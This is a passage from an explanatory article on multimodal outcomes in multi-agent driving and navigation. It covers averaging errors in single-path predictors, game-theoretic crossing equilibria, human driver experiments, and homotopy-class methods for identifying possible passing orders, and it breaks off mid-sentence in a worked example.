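# Several possible outcomes in multi-agent driving and navigation, and what models that predict only one leave out

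## What it means for a scene to have several possible outcomes

Multi-agent navigation is the problem of moving a vehicle or robot among other things that also move and react to it. It is hard partly because the same starting scene can plausibly end in several distinct ways. One of the simplest examples is two cars approaching a crossing without signs or traffic lights. They come from perpendicular roads at the same speed and would reach the middle together. Either can go first, but their positions and speeds do not determine which one will, and the drivers cannot talk to each other. Game theorists would call this a game with several equilibria.

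Roh, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Topological Invariance for Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, studied crossings of this kind with up to four cars. Most of the basic terms can be defined using their set-up. An agent is anything in the scene that moves and reacts. The agents here are cars, but in other settings they can be cyclists, pedestrians or robots. The ego vehicle is the one whose behaviour an engineer is planning or testing. In this study, it has access to every car's current and past positions, but not to where the others are heading or the rules they drive by. A trajectory is a sequence of positions, one for each time step. A joint future is a set of trajectories, one for every agent in the scene. The trajectories need to be considered together because it may be plausible for the ego vehicle to go now, and plausible for the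 other car to go now, but they would crash if both did.

A mode is a distinct kind of outcome around which many similar futures cluster, and a scene or forecast with several modes is multimodal. Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" usually describes a system that handles several kinds of data, such as images and text. In forecasting, as Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, it refers to the several futures that can follow from one observed past.

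The order of passing gives two separate modes rather than a continuum. Suppose the two paths overlap in a zone 4 m long, each car is 5 m long, and both drive at 10 m/s. Each car then occupies the zone for 0.9 seconds, and if the arrival times differ by less than that, both cars are in the zone at once. The collision-free joint futures therefore fall into two groups, one with the ego vehicle at least 0.9 seconds ahead and one with it at least 0.9 seconds behind. The drivers can vary their speeds freely within a group, but no series of small changes leads from one group to the other without passing through a collision.

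### Three ways in which futures differ

Two possible futures of the same scene may differ in the route an agent takes, such as whether a car turns or goes straight on. They may also differ in how agents resolve a conflict, such as who goes first at a crossing or on which side people pass each other on a pavement. Or the outcome may be the same except for small details, such as a car being half a metre further left or a fraction of a second later.

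Researchers use "mode" for different kinds of outcome, and Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) note in *Mode Collapse Happens* that the term has no unified definition. Some models define modes by the lane an agent is aiming for, some by a manoeuvre such as braking or changing lane, and some by whether an agent yields or goes. The choice affects which outcomes a model can represent. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), a forecasting model from the self-driving company Waymo, splits uncertainty into "intent", what an agent is trying to do, and "control", exactly how it does it. This covers routes and small variations well. But the model forecasts each agent separately (a marginal forecast), so it can represent yielding only as a slower path for one car, without linking that path to the other car's faster one.

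*Categorical Traffic Transformer* (Chen, Tonkens and Pavone, 2023) presents a traffic model with separate sets of labels for which lane each agent ends up in and how each pair of agents moves round each other. In one of the paper's scenes, an ambulance is merging. The ego vehicle can yield to it or not, and can also change lane or stay where it is, so "yield" alone covers two rather different manoeuvres. The paper also argues that a small variation in motion should not count as a new mode, since a planner needs distinct alternatives.

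What follows is mainly about how conflicts are resolved. Hugenholtz and colleagues argue that this is the most safety-critical part of driving, and they illustrate it with two forecasts of one intersection. The forecasts have similar average errors in the cars' final positions, but only one correctly predicts which car goes first. Routes still matter because they determine whether there is a conflict. If one car turns off before the paths meet, neither has to yield.

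### Where prediction sits in a driving system

A conventional automated car runs four stages in sequence. Perception turns sensor data into a list of tracked agents. In the system that Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues at Uber described in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), each entry held an agent's bounding box, position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of turn. Prediction uses that list and a map to produce future trajectories. Planning rules out paths for the car that might lead to a collision with those trajectories and chooses among the rest, and control then steers and brakes. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) stresses that the hand-over from prediction to planning is a design decision of its own. If the hand-over allows only one trajectory per agent, any alternatives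 the prediction stage found are lost.

Some companies combine stages of the driving system that others keep separate. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's system as modular, with components that engineers can test separately, Tesla's as a single network working from camera images, and Aurora's as detecting and forecasting in one step. Research systems go further. In *Perception in Plan* (2025), the network extends the ego vehicle's path step by step and, at each step, examines the part of the scene that the path is about to enter. Most existing systems, however, forecast the other agents first and then fit the ego vehicle's path to the forecast, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). The usual criticism of this order, made for example in *Pixel State Value Network for Combined Prediction and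 Planning in Interactive Environments* (2023), is that it often neglects how the ego vehicle influences the other agents. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists two remedies: passing results back and forth between the stages, and producing both at once. Neither remedy determines how many outcomes the system represents, and even a network that outputs all the agents' motion together may output only one version of it.

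### Four kinds of model of another agent

Whatever the architecture, something in the system has to stand for the other driver, and four kinds of model do this job.

A one-path model returns a single trajectory. The simplest versions extend the agent's current motion. When Cui and colleagues tested a physics-based filter of this type, its average error was 0.54 m one second ahead and 10.58 m six seconds ahead; a trained network with one output had an average error of 4.14 m at six seconds. Recent work still uses one-path prediction. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) treats passing each obstacle on the left and on the right as separate modes for the ego vehicle. Four obstacles therefore give sixteen combinations, and the planner being imitated solves an optimisation problem for each one. In all of these problems,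 however, each moving obstacle follows the same straight line at constant velocity. Log replay, in which simulated traffic repeats its recorded motion, also gives each agent only one path.

Models that predict only one path remain in use partly because they are often right and need little computation. Chai and colleagues found that most vehicles in their driving data were either stationary or going straight at a constant speed. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, "predict then plan", as computationally efficient but unable to account for how the agents react to each other, because the other agent's predicted actions stay fixed while the robot plans.

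A fixed-response model repairs that. It is a function that takes the scene and a candidate ego action and returns what the other agent will do:

*u*<sub>H</sub> = *g*(*x*, *u*<sub>R</sub>)

Here *x* is the state of the scene, *u*<sub>R</sub> the robot car's planned controls and *u*<sub>H</sub> the human's. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) derives the function by assuming that the human driver minimises a cost known to the robot car and takes the robot's plan as given, without trying to influence it. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes the same idea as a "best response". A robot with such a model can predict that its own motion will change what people do, and can coordinate with them.

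A model that predicts one human response to each ego action is still single-valued. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a model in which the human yields if the autonomous car merges in front and accelerates otherwise. At the crossing, such a model might predict that the other car brakes whenever the ego vehicle keeps going and goes whenever the ego vehicle slows down. The model leaves no uncertainty about how the other driver will respond, so the planner can choose the ego action that leads to whichever outcome it scores highest. It will treat continuing as safe, because in the model the other car always brakes when the ego vehicle continues.

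Real drivers vary more than a fixed-response model allows, since it predicts only one human response to each robot action. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) considers a driver who is signalling a lane change while another car blocks the way. That driver may speed up and pass in front, or brake and let the other car go first. The paper's model therefore learns a distribution over human actions for each candidate robot action. A smaller change can give a fixed-response model some of this variety. If the planner keeps several guesses about the human's preferences and computes a response for each, it has several possible futures for one robot action.

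A single-peak distribution, most often a Gaussian (bell curve), spreads the predicted futures around one centre. It describes small variations well, but when there are two possible routes or two possible orders of passing, it can only widen to cover both.

The remaining kind is a distribution or set with several distinct members. Its most common form is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves with one curve for each mode. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) calls the Gaussian mixture a de facto standard in motion forecasting. MultiPath, an early example, starts from a fixed set of typical trajectories, gives each a probability, and adjusts each to the scene with a Gaussian spread around it. A model that produces many trajectories belongs to this group only if they cover distinct outcomes. If the other car yields in all twenty sampled futures, for example, the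 samples represent a single mode.

### What averaging does to two outcomes

The difference between one peak and several shows most plainly in a small calculation. An obstacle stands in the middle of a road. Half of all drivers pass 2 m to the left of its centre and half pass 2 m to the right. A model must predict one lateral position *a*, and its training penalises the squared error. The expected penalty is

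½(*a* + 2)² + ½(*a* − 2)² = *a*² + 4

which is smallest at *a* = 0, in the middle of the obstacle. There the penalty is 4. A prediction of 2 m to the left, which is exactly right half the time, scores 8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the one place where nobody drives.

A single bell curve does no better, because the one that fits these drivers best is centred at 0, in the middle of the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 2 m. Its density there is about 1.6 times its density at either real path, and it puts about 38% of its probability within a metre of the obstacle's centre. If 70% of drivers go left, the squared-error prediction moves only to 0.8 m left of centre, which is still inside any obstacle wider than 1.6 m. Penalising the absolute error instead gives every position between the two paths the same score when drivers split evenly, including positions inside the obstacle.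 With the 70–30 split, the best prediction under absolute error is the left-hand path, which drivers do take, but it leaves out the 30% who go right. Two bell curves with a weight of one half each describe the evenly split drivers correctly, but a planner that averages them will again predict a position in the middle of the obstacle.

Averaging the possible outcomes can also produce a timing that matches none of them. Suppose the other car at the crossing reaches the conflict zone 1.5 seconds before the ego vehicle half the time and 1.5 seconds after it the other half. The average is a simultaneous arrival. This error is harder to spot than a predicted path through a solid obstacle, because a car approaching at an intermediate speed looks normal.

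Trained models do average over possible outcomes. Chai and colleagues built a toy junction where simulated cars took the left, middle and right branches with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A single-trajectory model predicted the mean of all three, with an uncertainty that grew as the branches spread apart. For a real vehicle nearing an intersection, Cui and colleagues' one-output network predicted roughly the mean of going straight and turning right. Averaging can also cause errors when a robot chooses its own action. *RoCUS* (2020) describes a navigation controller trained on example paths with a squared-error penalty. When the examples go round an obstacle on both sides, the penalty drives the output towards the average and the robot hits the obstacle head-on.

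Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, compared one Gaussian with a mixture of two inside a planner that samples many candidate control sequences and averages the good ones. Near an obstacle, the single Gaussian tended to keep the simulated car heading straight at it. With one round of averaging per action, the planner rejected 56% of the single Gaussian's sampled trajectories and 51% of the mixture's. With five rounds, it rejected about 46% of each, so extra computation can hide the problem by letting the single Gaussian settle on one side. In another test, the obstacle grew and made the chosen right-hand route the worse one. The mixture, which had kept some weight on the left, switched to that side, while the single Gaussian stayed concentrated on the right.

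A model whose predicted distribution has a single peak at each time step can still produce several distinct paths. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a constructed example in which a simulated agent draws every small movement from one Gaussian whose centre depends on the agent's current position. A random nudge to one side early on shifts the centre of the next draw, the nudges build up, and 128 runs from the same starting point divide between the two sides of an obstacle. The effect also appeared in a simulated kitchen robot packing lunches, which succeeded in three of 32 attempts from the same start and moved the objects in two different orders. These examples show that the effect occurs, but not how often, or whether the routes appear in the right proportions. An engineer who inspects only the output for one time step could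 wrongly conclude that such a model allows only one outcome. The reliable check is to run the model many times from the same scene and compare the complete trajectories.

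## Why interacting agents reach different outcomes from the same start

Sometimes the other driver has already decided what to do, but the ego vehicle cannot detect the decision. At other times the driver has not yet decided, and will do so partly by watching the ego vehicle. Both situations call for a forecast with several possible outcomes, but better sensors can fully remove the uncertainty only in the first.

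### Hidden goals, temperament and attention

The simplest hidden cause of different outcomes is an agent's goal. A driver nearing a crossing knows whether they will turn, but the ego vehicle does not, so its forecast needs to include both possibilities until a turn signal or a change of speed reveals the plan. Earlier movement can also give clues. *Generative Modeling of Multimodal Multi-Human Behavior* (Ivanovic, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) forecasts the paths of professional basketball players partly from their interaction so far, because that history helps a model infer hidden states that affect what a player does next.

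Drivers with the same goal still differ in the risks they accept. Gap-acceptance experiments measure this by asking people to choose between going through a gap in traffic and waiting. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022), sixteen people drove through a simulated city and turned left across the path of an oncoming car. The car appeared once the driver had stopped, at a distance of 90, 120 or 150 m and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving, and it held its speed whatever the driver did. Over 1,878 turns, the drivers went first 47% of the time and waited 53%.

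The drivers went more often when the gap was longer, in time or in distance. *Are you sure?* (2024), a later left-turn experiment, found the same two effects. With the smallest gap, 4 seconds and 90 m, Zgonnikov's sixteen drivers went in only 11 of roughly 210 turns. The drivers differed in which cues they used. Two seemed to decide mostly by distance, while distance made little difference to another.

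Since the oncoming car never reacted, negotiation cannot explain why some turns ended one way and some the other. Part of the variation came from the gaps and part from differences between drivers, but a single driver can also choose differently when the same gap comes round again. Psychologists often describe this with an evidence accumulation model, in which a driver gathers noisy evidence for and against going until the total reaches a boundary. In its basic form, the total *D* changes as

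d*D* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

where *v* is the average strength of the evidence for going, *W* is a random walk and *σ* is the size of the noise. The driver goes if *D* reaches *a* and waits if it reaches −*a*. Starting from zero, the probability of going is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2*va*/*σ*²</sup>). If *va*/*σ*² is 2, the driver goes 98% of the time. If it is 0.5, a more borderline gap, the driver goes 73% of the time and waits in the rest, with nothing about the scene having changed.

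Zgonnikov and colleagues extended this model so that the evidence changes as the car approaches and the boundaries move closer together as time runs out. The extended model reproduced most of their drivers' choices and response times, and it predicted behaviour in conditions they had left out of the fitting. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. In several comparisons, these models explained when people respond better than a fixed delay or a fixed threshold did, but they did not consistently outperform other kinds of model. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data.

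Drivers' attention also varies. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tracked the eyes of ten pairs of drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets, with one driver in each pair on a highway and the other on its on-ramp. In a trial that the paper presents as typical, the highway driver looked at the other car four times, for 2.2 seconds in total. Between glances, a driver acts on what they saw earlier.

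The same experiment offers limited evidence of differences in temperament. In half the trials, each participant interacted with an automated car without knowing it, and 13 of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently. Asked how they had responded, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. These are recollections from a questionnaire, but they suggest that two drivers can respond to the same odd behaviour in opposite ways.

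### How small differences grow

Two drivers who watch each other form a feedback loop, and such a loop can turn a tiny lead into a clear order of passing. Let *d* be the number of seconds by which the ego vehicle would reach the conflict zone ahead of the other car. Suppose that the driver who is ahead speeds up a little and the one behind slows down a little, so that the lead grows in proportion to its size:

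d*d*/d*t* = *kd*, which gives *d*(*t*) = *d*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*kt*</sup>

With *k* = 1 per second, a lead of 0.05 seconds takes 2.9 seconds to grow to 0.9 seconds, the separation the two cars needed in the earlier crossing example. A deficit of 0.05 seconds grows just as fast in the other direction. The two starting points differ by 0.1 seconds, or one metre of road at 10 m/s, but lead to opposite crossing orders.

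Real drivers are nearly that sensitive. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) seated nine pairs of people at linked simulators with a top-down view of two roads merging into one. Each person controlled only a gas pedal and a brake. The cars came out of a tunnel at about 10 m/s, 50 m before the merge point, and would collide if neither driver acted. Neither driver had right of way. They could not see or hear each other and could communicate only through the motion of their cars. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and after a crash both had to wait 20 seconds. Each pair drove eleven combinations of starting position and speed ten times each, for 990 trials in total.

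The researchers described each start by its projected headway, the distance by which one car would lead at the merge point if both held their speed. In their fitted regression, each extra metre roughly tripled a driver's odds of merging first. At the same projected headway, the faster car tended to go second, probably because it usually came out of the tunnel behind the other.

In five of the ten conditions that gave one driver some advantage, the same driver went first in every trial that did not end in a collision. A sixth condition had a single exception. In the other four, the regression estimates that the less favoured driver went first in 5% to 18% of encounters, depending on the condition. When neither driver had any advantage, each went first almost equally often. Encounters in that condition also took the longest to resolve and produced the most collisions, five in 90 trials.

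Feedback can also undo a partly formed agreement. In a second paper, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) built simulated drivers to match these eighteen people. Each simulated driver has a plan, a belief about where the other car will be, and a personal limit on acceptable risk. It changes its plan when the perceived chance of a collision passes that limit. In two of ten runs of one condition, a simulated driver accelerated, then switched to braking after the other had begun to brake in response to the acceleration. Both were then slowing down, and the first had to stop completely. The human drivers sometimes switched strategy too, but they never came to a standstill, and their misunderstandings ended in a milder speed change or in a crash. Overall, people collided in 28 of the 990 trials and the simulated drivers in 29.

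### A crossing game with two equilibria

Everything so far could in principle come down to facts about the drivers or the scene that an observer has not measured. Game theory supplies a cause of a different kind. Suppose two drivers at the crossing each choose once, at the same moment, between going and yielding. Both know all the payoffs, shown here with the ego driver's first:

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
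|---|---|---|
| Ego driver goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Ego driver yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose the ego driver goes and the other yields. Yielding would lower the ego driver's payoff from 2 to 0, and going would lower the other driver's from 1 to −10, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse order is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two combinations are not, because either driver could gain by going when both yield, or by yielding when both go.

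There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability *q*, the ego driver expects

from going: −10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 12*q*

from yielding: 1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = *q*

Going and waiting have the same expected payoff when *q* = 2/13, about 15%. If both drivers go with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy. Both then go in 4/169 of encounters (about 2.4%), both wait in 121/169 (about 72%), and one goes while the other yields in only 26%. Each driver expects a payoff of 0.15, whereas drivers who took turns going first would average 1.5. But this mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both drivers use the same strategy, so drivers who reason identically will arrive at it when nothing distinguishes them.

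Drivers who both wait can try again. If waiting carries no penalty and they repeat the game until somebody goes, each driver's probability of going in a given round falls to 1/12, because each can hold out for the other to move. The chance that the encounter ends in a crash is then 1/23, or about 4.3%. This is higher than in the single round because after every stalemate both drivers might go in the next round.

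Engineers often assume that the other driver will play a best response, meaning the choice that gives that driver the best outcome given what the ego vehicle does. In this game, the best response is to yield if the other vehicle goes and to go if it yields, so both orders of passing fit the assumption equally well. Predicting which will occur also requires knowing what each driver expects the other to do. If each mistakenly expects the other to yield, both will go, even though each has chosen the best response to what they expected.

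The fixed-response model from the previous section avoids this problem only by letting the ego vehicle choose first and get the payoff of 2. It doesn't explain why the other driver should agree to go second, and if the other car runs the same planner, both cars go.

### What selects one of the equilibria

In the crossing game, going is the better choice only if the driver thinks the chance that the other will also go is below 2/13, which means being at least 85% sure that the other will yield. If a driver values a crash at −*C* instead of −10, the limit becomes 2/(3 + *C*). A driver who values a crash at −100 must be 98% sure that the other will yield, while one who values it at −4 need only be 71% sure. A right of way, a custom or a signal selects an equilibrium by leading one driver to put this chance below their own limit and the other to put it above theirs. A traffic light does this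 almost perfectly. The driver with the green light expects the other to stop, the driver with the red light expects the other to go, and neither gains by disobeying.

Right of way without a light is weaker. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how 50 licensed drivers in New York City behaved in a virtual-reality simulator when they met an automated car at a crossing with yield signs. The automated car matched the driver's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. It then followed one of three programs: never yield, always yield, or decide as a network trained on encounters between human drivers would. Adding up the paper's counts gives the number of trials in which the human driver crossed first:

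| Automated car's program | Automated car had right of way | Human had right of way | Right of way ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 3 of 71 | 4 of 74 | 3 of 50 |
| Imitates human drivers | 34 of 75 | 52 of 75 | 30 of 50 |
| Always yields | 54 of 75 | 61 of 75 | 36 of 49 |

Human drivers facing the car that imitated people crossed first in 69% of trials when they had right of way and 45% when they didn't. Right of way had a clear effect, but the less expected order still occurred in roughly a third or more of the trials. People facing the car that never yielded gave way almost every time, even when they had right of way. The other car's visible behaviour influenced people more than the sign did. Nobody risks injury in a simulator, so the exact shares may differ on a road.

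Road layout can act like a priority rule. In Scarì and colleagues' experiment, the car already on the highway usually stayed ahead and the one on the ramp merged behind it. About 1% of encounters between two people ended in a collision. In the earlier symmetrical merge, where neither car had priority, each driver went first almost equally often when neither had a head start. The comparison is loose because the later experiment also used a first-person view and its cars had no mirrors.

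Pedestrians who meet head-on have no signs or priority rules to follow, so they rely on convention. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, filmed forty people in a corridor 7.9 m long and 1.75 m wide. Participants walked the corridor alone, then past someone standing in the middle, and then past someone walking the other way. They mostly kept their speed and adjusted their direction when the other person was off to one side, but slowed down and had to choose a side when the person was straight ahead. They slightly preferred the right when passing someone standing still, and preferred it much more strongly when both people were walking.

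Two people interacting could strengthen a weak bias that each has alone. Two walkers pass cleanly if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If each steps right with probability 2/3, then on any try both step right with probability 4/9 and both step left with probability 1/9. Pairs who block each other try again, so four out of five pairs end up passing on the right.

*Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* (Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues, 2016) partly replicates the corridor result. Participants used a mouse and keyboard to steer through a virtual copy of the corridor. Pairs passed on the right in more than 95% of encounters, compared with 81% in the real corridor. The virtual participants were in Switzerland and the real ones in France, so the difference between the two figures means little, but both groups preferred the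 right.

In the 2009 paper, Moussaïd and colleagues explain the preferred side as having begun by accident. Either side works if both people choose it, so each person does better by following the majority, and a small early majority grows until nearly everyone follows it. Different places could therefore end up with different customs. The paper reports that pedestrians in Japan prefer the left, and that those in some parts of Great Britain keep right although cars there drive on the left. *Go left or right?* (2019) also treats the preference as a cultural bias that differs between regions. A convention works more easily here than at a crossing, because neither walker much minds which side they take, whereas each driver would rather go first.

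Position and speed often determine who goes first before the agents have had time to negotiate. In the merging simulator, many drivers accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control, and in most trials one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. Siebinga and colleagues take this as evidence that both drivers interpreted the starting situation the same way. But they acknowledge that each person faced the same opponent 110 times and may simply have learned that opponent's habits.

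Drivers use signals to change what other drivers expect. They can signal with a turn indicator or a wave, or through motion, such as slowing early or creeping forward. A signal is most convincing when the sender can no longer take it back. A car moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so once it is closer than that to the conflict zone, it can't stop before the zone to yield. The other driver's only good response is then to yield. If both cars pass that point together, neither has a good response left, because neither can stop in time.

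### Would complete information leave only one outcome?

A sceptic could accept all these experiments and still argue that each encounter has only one possible future, fixed by the cars' exact positions and the drivers' states of mind. On this view, a forecast has several modes only because the sensors missed some of that information.

Siebinga and colleagues discuss an earlier study of recorded traffic that labelled highway drivers "courteous" if they slowed down for a merging car and "rude" if they overtook it. They warn that starting positions and speeds, which are uncontrolled in recorded traffic, may explain much of this apparent difference in character. In their own experiment, starting positions and speeds were enough to predict which driver went first in half of the conditions where one driver had an advantage. Knowing who is driving also helps predict the order. When neither driver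 had an advantage, the estimated chance that the left-hand driver would go first ranged from 24% in one pair to 54% in another.

But those are probabilities for known pairs in a known starting position, and none is close to 0 or 100%. The sceptic may be right that a finer measurement would have found the cause, perhaps in where a driver was looking. The noise in an accumulation model stands for whatever the modeller cannot measure, and does not show that the brain is truly random. Still, finer measurement has limited practical use in engineering. With feedback like that in the toy model above, measuring the lead ten times more precisely lets an observer predict the order only 2.3 seconds earlier.

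The crossing game poses a more basic problem for the sceptic, because it has two pure equilibria even though both drivers know all the choices and payoffs. To predict a single outcome, the sceptic must also count what each driver expects the other to do as an unknown fact. An onlooker who knew both drivers' expectations, and the rules they use to revise them, could simulate the encounter and might well find only one outcome.

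Unlike an onlooker, the ego vehicle makes one of the two choices itself. Even if it knew for certain that the other driver would go if the ego vehicle slowed down and yield if it kept going, two outcomes would still be possible, one for each action the ego vehicle might take. No sensor can detect which will happen until the ego vehicle chooses, but the vehicle can have a separate forecast for each of its own actions.

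More than one outcome can remain possible even when the ego vehicle's behaviour is fixed. In the scenario with ambiguous right of way, the automated car programmed to always yield still crossed first in 13 of 49 trials, when the person did not take the offered turn. The car programmed to never yield crossed first in 47 of 50. Never yielding can therefore make the order nearly certain, but it leads to a crash whenever the other driver does not give way, while yielding leaves the order open. Each driver seems to have met each program about once in this scenario, so we cannot tell from these counts how much of the variation would disappear if the car had information about the individual driver.

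Agents that think alike do not necessarily coordinate. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) recreated the merging task with language models driving both cars. In each trial, the cars ran separate copies of the same 2025 model with the same instructions and mirrored views of the road, though each copy's output involved some random sampling. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 never collided in 110 trials, but they kept an average gap of 9.3 m at the merge, compared with 3.9 m for people. Two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in 25% of trials. Gemini also responded to differences in speed in the opposite way from people, so its crashes may be due to poor judgement as well as a failure to agree on who should go first.

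Better sensing would still remove much of the uncertainty. It could reveal a turn signal, a driver looking at a phone, or a head start of half a metre, and a longer record of someone's driving would give some indication of their temperament. It would help least in near-ties, where both drivers are still adjusting to each other. Those periods are short. Siebinga and colleagues measured the time until the two cars would no longer collide if they kept their current speeds. The fitted time was about 1.6 seconds when neither driver had an advantage, and 0.6 seconds when the car that went first had a 4 m projected headway and no difference in speed. At 10 m/s, a car covers 16 m of a 50 m approach in 1.6 seconds, and the ego vehicle has to choose its own speed throughout.

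## Working out which outcomes a scene allows

An engineer can work out the possible outcomes of a scene by finding the pairs of agents whose paths will meet, labeling the ways each pair can resolve the conflict, testing which of those are physically possible, and repeating the test until only one remains. Hugenholtz and colleagues describe such a procedure for recorded traffic as part of a method for checking forecasts.

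### Finding the pairs that conflict

Most pairs of agents never compete for the same space. To find those that do, Hugenholtz and colleagues compare every position on one vehicle's path with every position on the other's, regardless of when each vehicle was there. Points less than 1.5 m apart count as shared path, because two narrow cars whose centre lines come that close would touch. A pair qualifies if the vehicles start on separate paths and later enter the shared stretch within 6 seconds of each other. These conditions exclude cars following each other in a lane and cars that use the same junction at different times.

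In nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, 16,756 pairs of agents appeared together. Only 730 of these pairs moved from separate paths onto a shared one, and in 351 (2.1% of all pairs) the two agents did so within 6 seconds of each other.

The filter uses each vehicle's whole recorded path, including the part that an automated car would not have seen yet. On the road, the search has to cover every plausible combination of routes. *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference* (Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa, 2020) simulates a four-way junction where each of three other cars might turn left, turn right or go straight on, which gives 27 combinations. A given pair of cars may conflict in only some of them.

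### Homotopy classes and the winding angle

The next step is to sort a pair's joint futures into homotopy classes, which formalize the two groups at the first crossing. Two joint futures with the same start and end are in the same class if small changes can turn one into the other without a collision.

For two cars on fixed paths, a diagram can show the classes, with car A's progress on the horizontal axis and car B's on the vertical axis. The positions at which the cars would overlap form a solid block in the middle. *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints* (Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle, 2013) calculates the block's size for rectangular robots on perpendicular paths. Its extent along each axis is the length of one robot plus the width of the other. At the crossing described at the start, with a 4 m zone and 5 m cars, the block is a 9 m square.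 Each encounter is a line from the bottom left of the diagram to the top right. Neither car reverses, so the line never goes left or down, and it must pass either below the block (A goes first) or above it (B goes first).

Software usually tells the classes apart by the winding angle. Draw a line from B to A and add up the changes in its direction as both cars move:

Δ*θ* = Σ (*θ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>)

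Here *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of the line at time step *i*. Each change in direction must first be brought into the range from −180° to 180°, or the total jumps by a full turn whenever the line passes the direction where the angle scale restarts. *CogDrive* (2025), a combined prediction and planning system, makes this adjustment.

Suppose car A drives east from 40 m before the crossing point, car B drives north from 50 m before it, and both finish 50 m beyond it. The line from B to A points roughly north-west at the start and south-east at the end. If A crosses first, the line swings through north and east, a clockwise turn of about 174°. If B crosses first, it swings through west and south, a counterclockwise turn of about 186°. Because these turns are in opposite directions, they differ by exactly one full turn, whatever the cars' speeds.

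The sign of the angle therefore shows who went first, but only if the layout is known. If B came from the north instead, a clockwise turn would mean that B had gone first. For two people walking towards each other, the sign shows which side they pass on. The line between them makes half a turn, counterclockwise if each keeps to their own right and clockwise if each keeps to their own left.

Forecasts of the same scene rarely end at exactly the same positions, so the strict definition of homotopy, which requires shared endpoints, seldom applies to them. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Veer and colleagues, 2023) introduced "free-end" homotopy classes, which drop that requirement. It labels a pair of agents clockwise or counterclockwise if their winding angle, the angle through which the line between them turns, passes a threshold, and static if it does not. A car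 and the one it follows along a straight road are labeled static, because the line between them hardly turns.

Hugenholtz and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which leaves only the two turning classes. They argue that a fixed threshold can be ambiguous because the winding angle also depends on the road layout and the length of the forecast. Their filter has already removed most of the pairs that would be static.

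### Testing which orders are still possible

Hugenholtz and colleagues test whether an order is still possible by simulating two alternatives at each moment of a recording, one in which A accelerates while B brakes and one in which B accelerates while A brakes. Both vehicles keep to their recorded paths and change only their speeds. Acceleration and braking stay within 1.47 m/s² and sideways acceleration within 1.18 m/s², limits based on research into passenger comfort. No vehicle may exceed the highest speed in the scene. The test rejects an alternative if the simulated vehicles collide.

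The collision check represents each car by three discs as wide as the car, centred on its middle and its two bumpers. This is quick, but the discs don't cover the whole car. On a car 4.7 m long and 1.7 m wide, they leave two gaps of 0.65 m, so the check could occasionally miss a collision, as the paper acknowledges.

Two simulations are enough to work out whether A or B can get through first. In one, A accelerates as hard as the limits allow and B brakes as hard as they allow. In the other, they swap roles. Each simulation is the most favourable case for its order, so if A cannot get through first in the one where it accelerates, no gentler combination on the same paths will work. The first moment at which only one order, or homotopy class, is still possible is called the "inevitable homotopy state". In one recorded encounter, sampled twice a second, both orders were possible for 11 successive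 frames and only one from the twelfth.

An order that passes this test is possible if both drivers cooperate, but guaranteeing an order requires testing the worst case. Gregoire and colleagues let a robot that must yield accelerate only if it could still yield after speeding up for one control step just as the robot with priority brakes.

### A worked example

Car A is 40 m from the conflict point and car B is 50 m from it, and both are travelling at 10 m/s. Each can accelerate or brake at up to 1.47 m/s², and the second car must arrive at least 1.5 seconds after the first. If neither changes speed, A arrives after 4 seconds and B after 5, so the gap is too short.

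A car *x* metres from the point reaches it after

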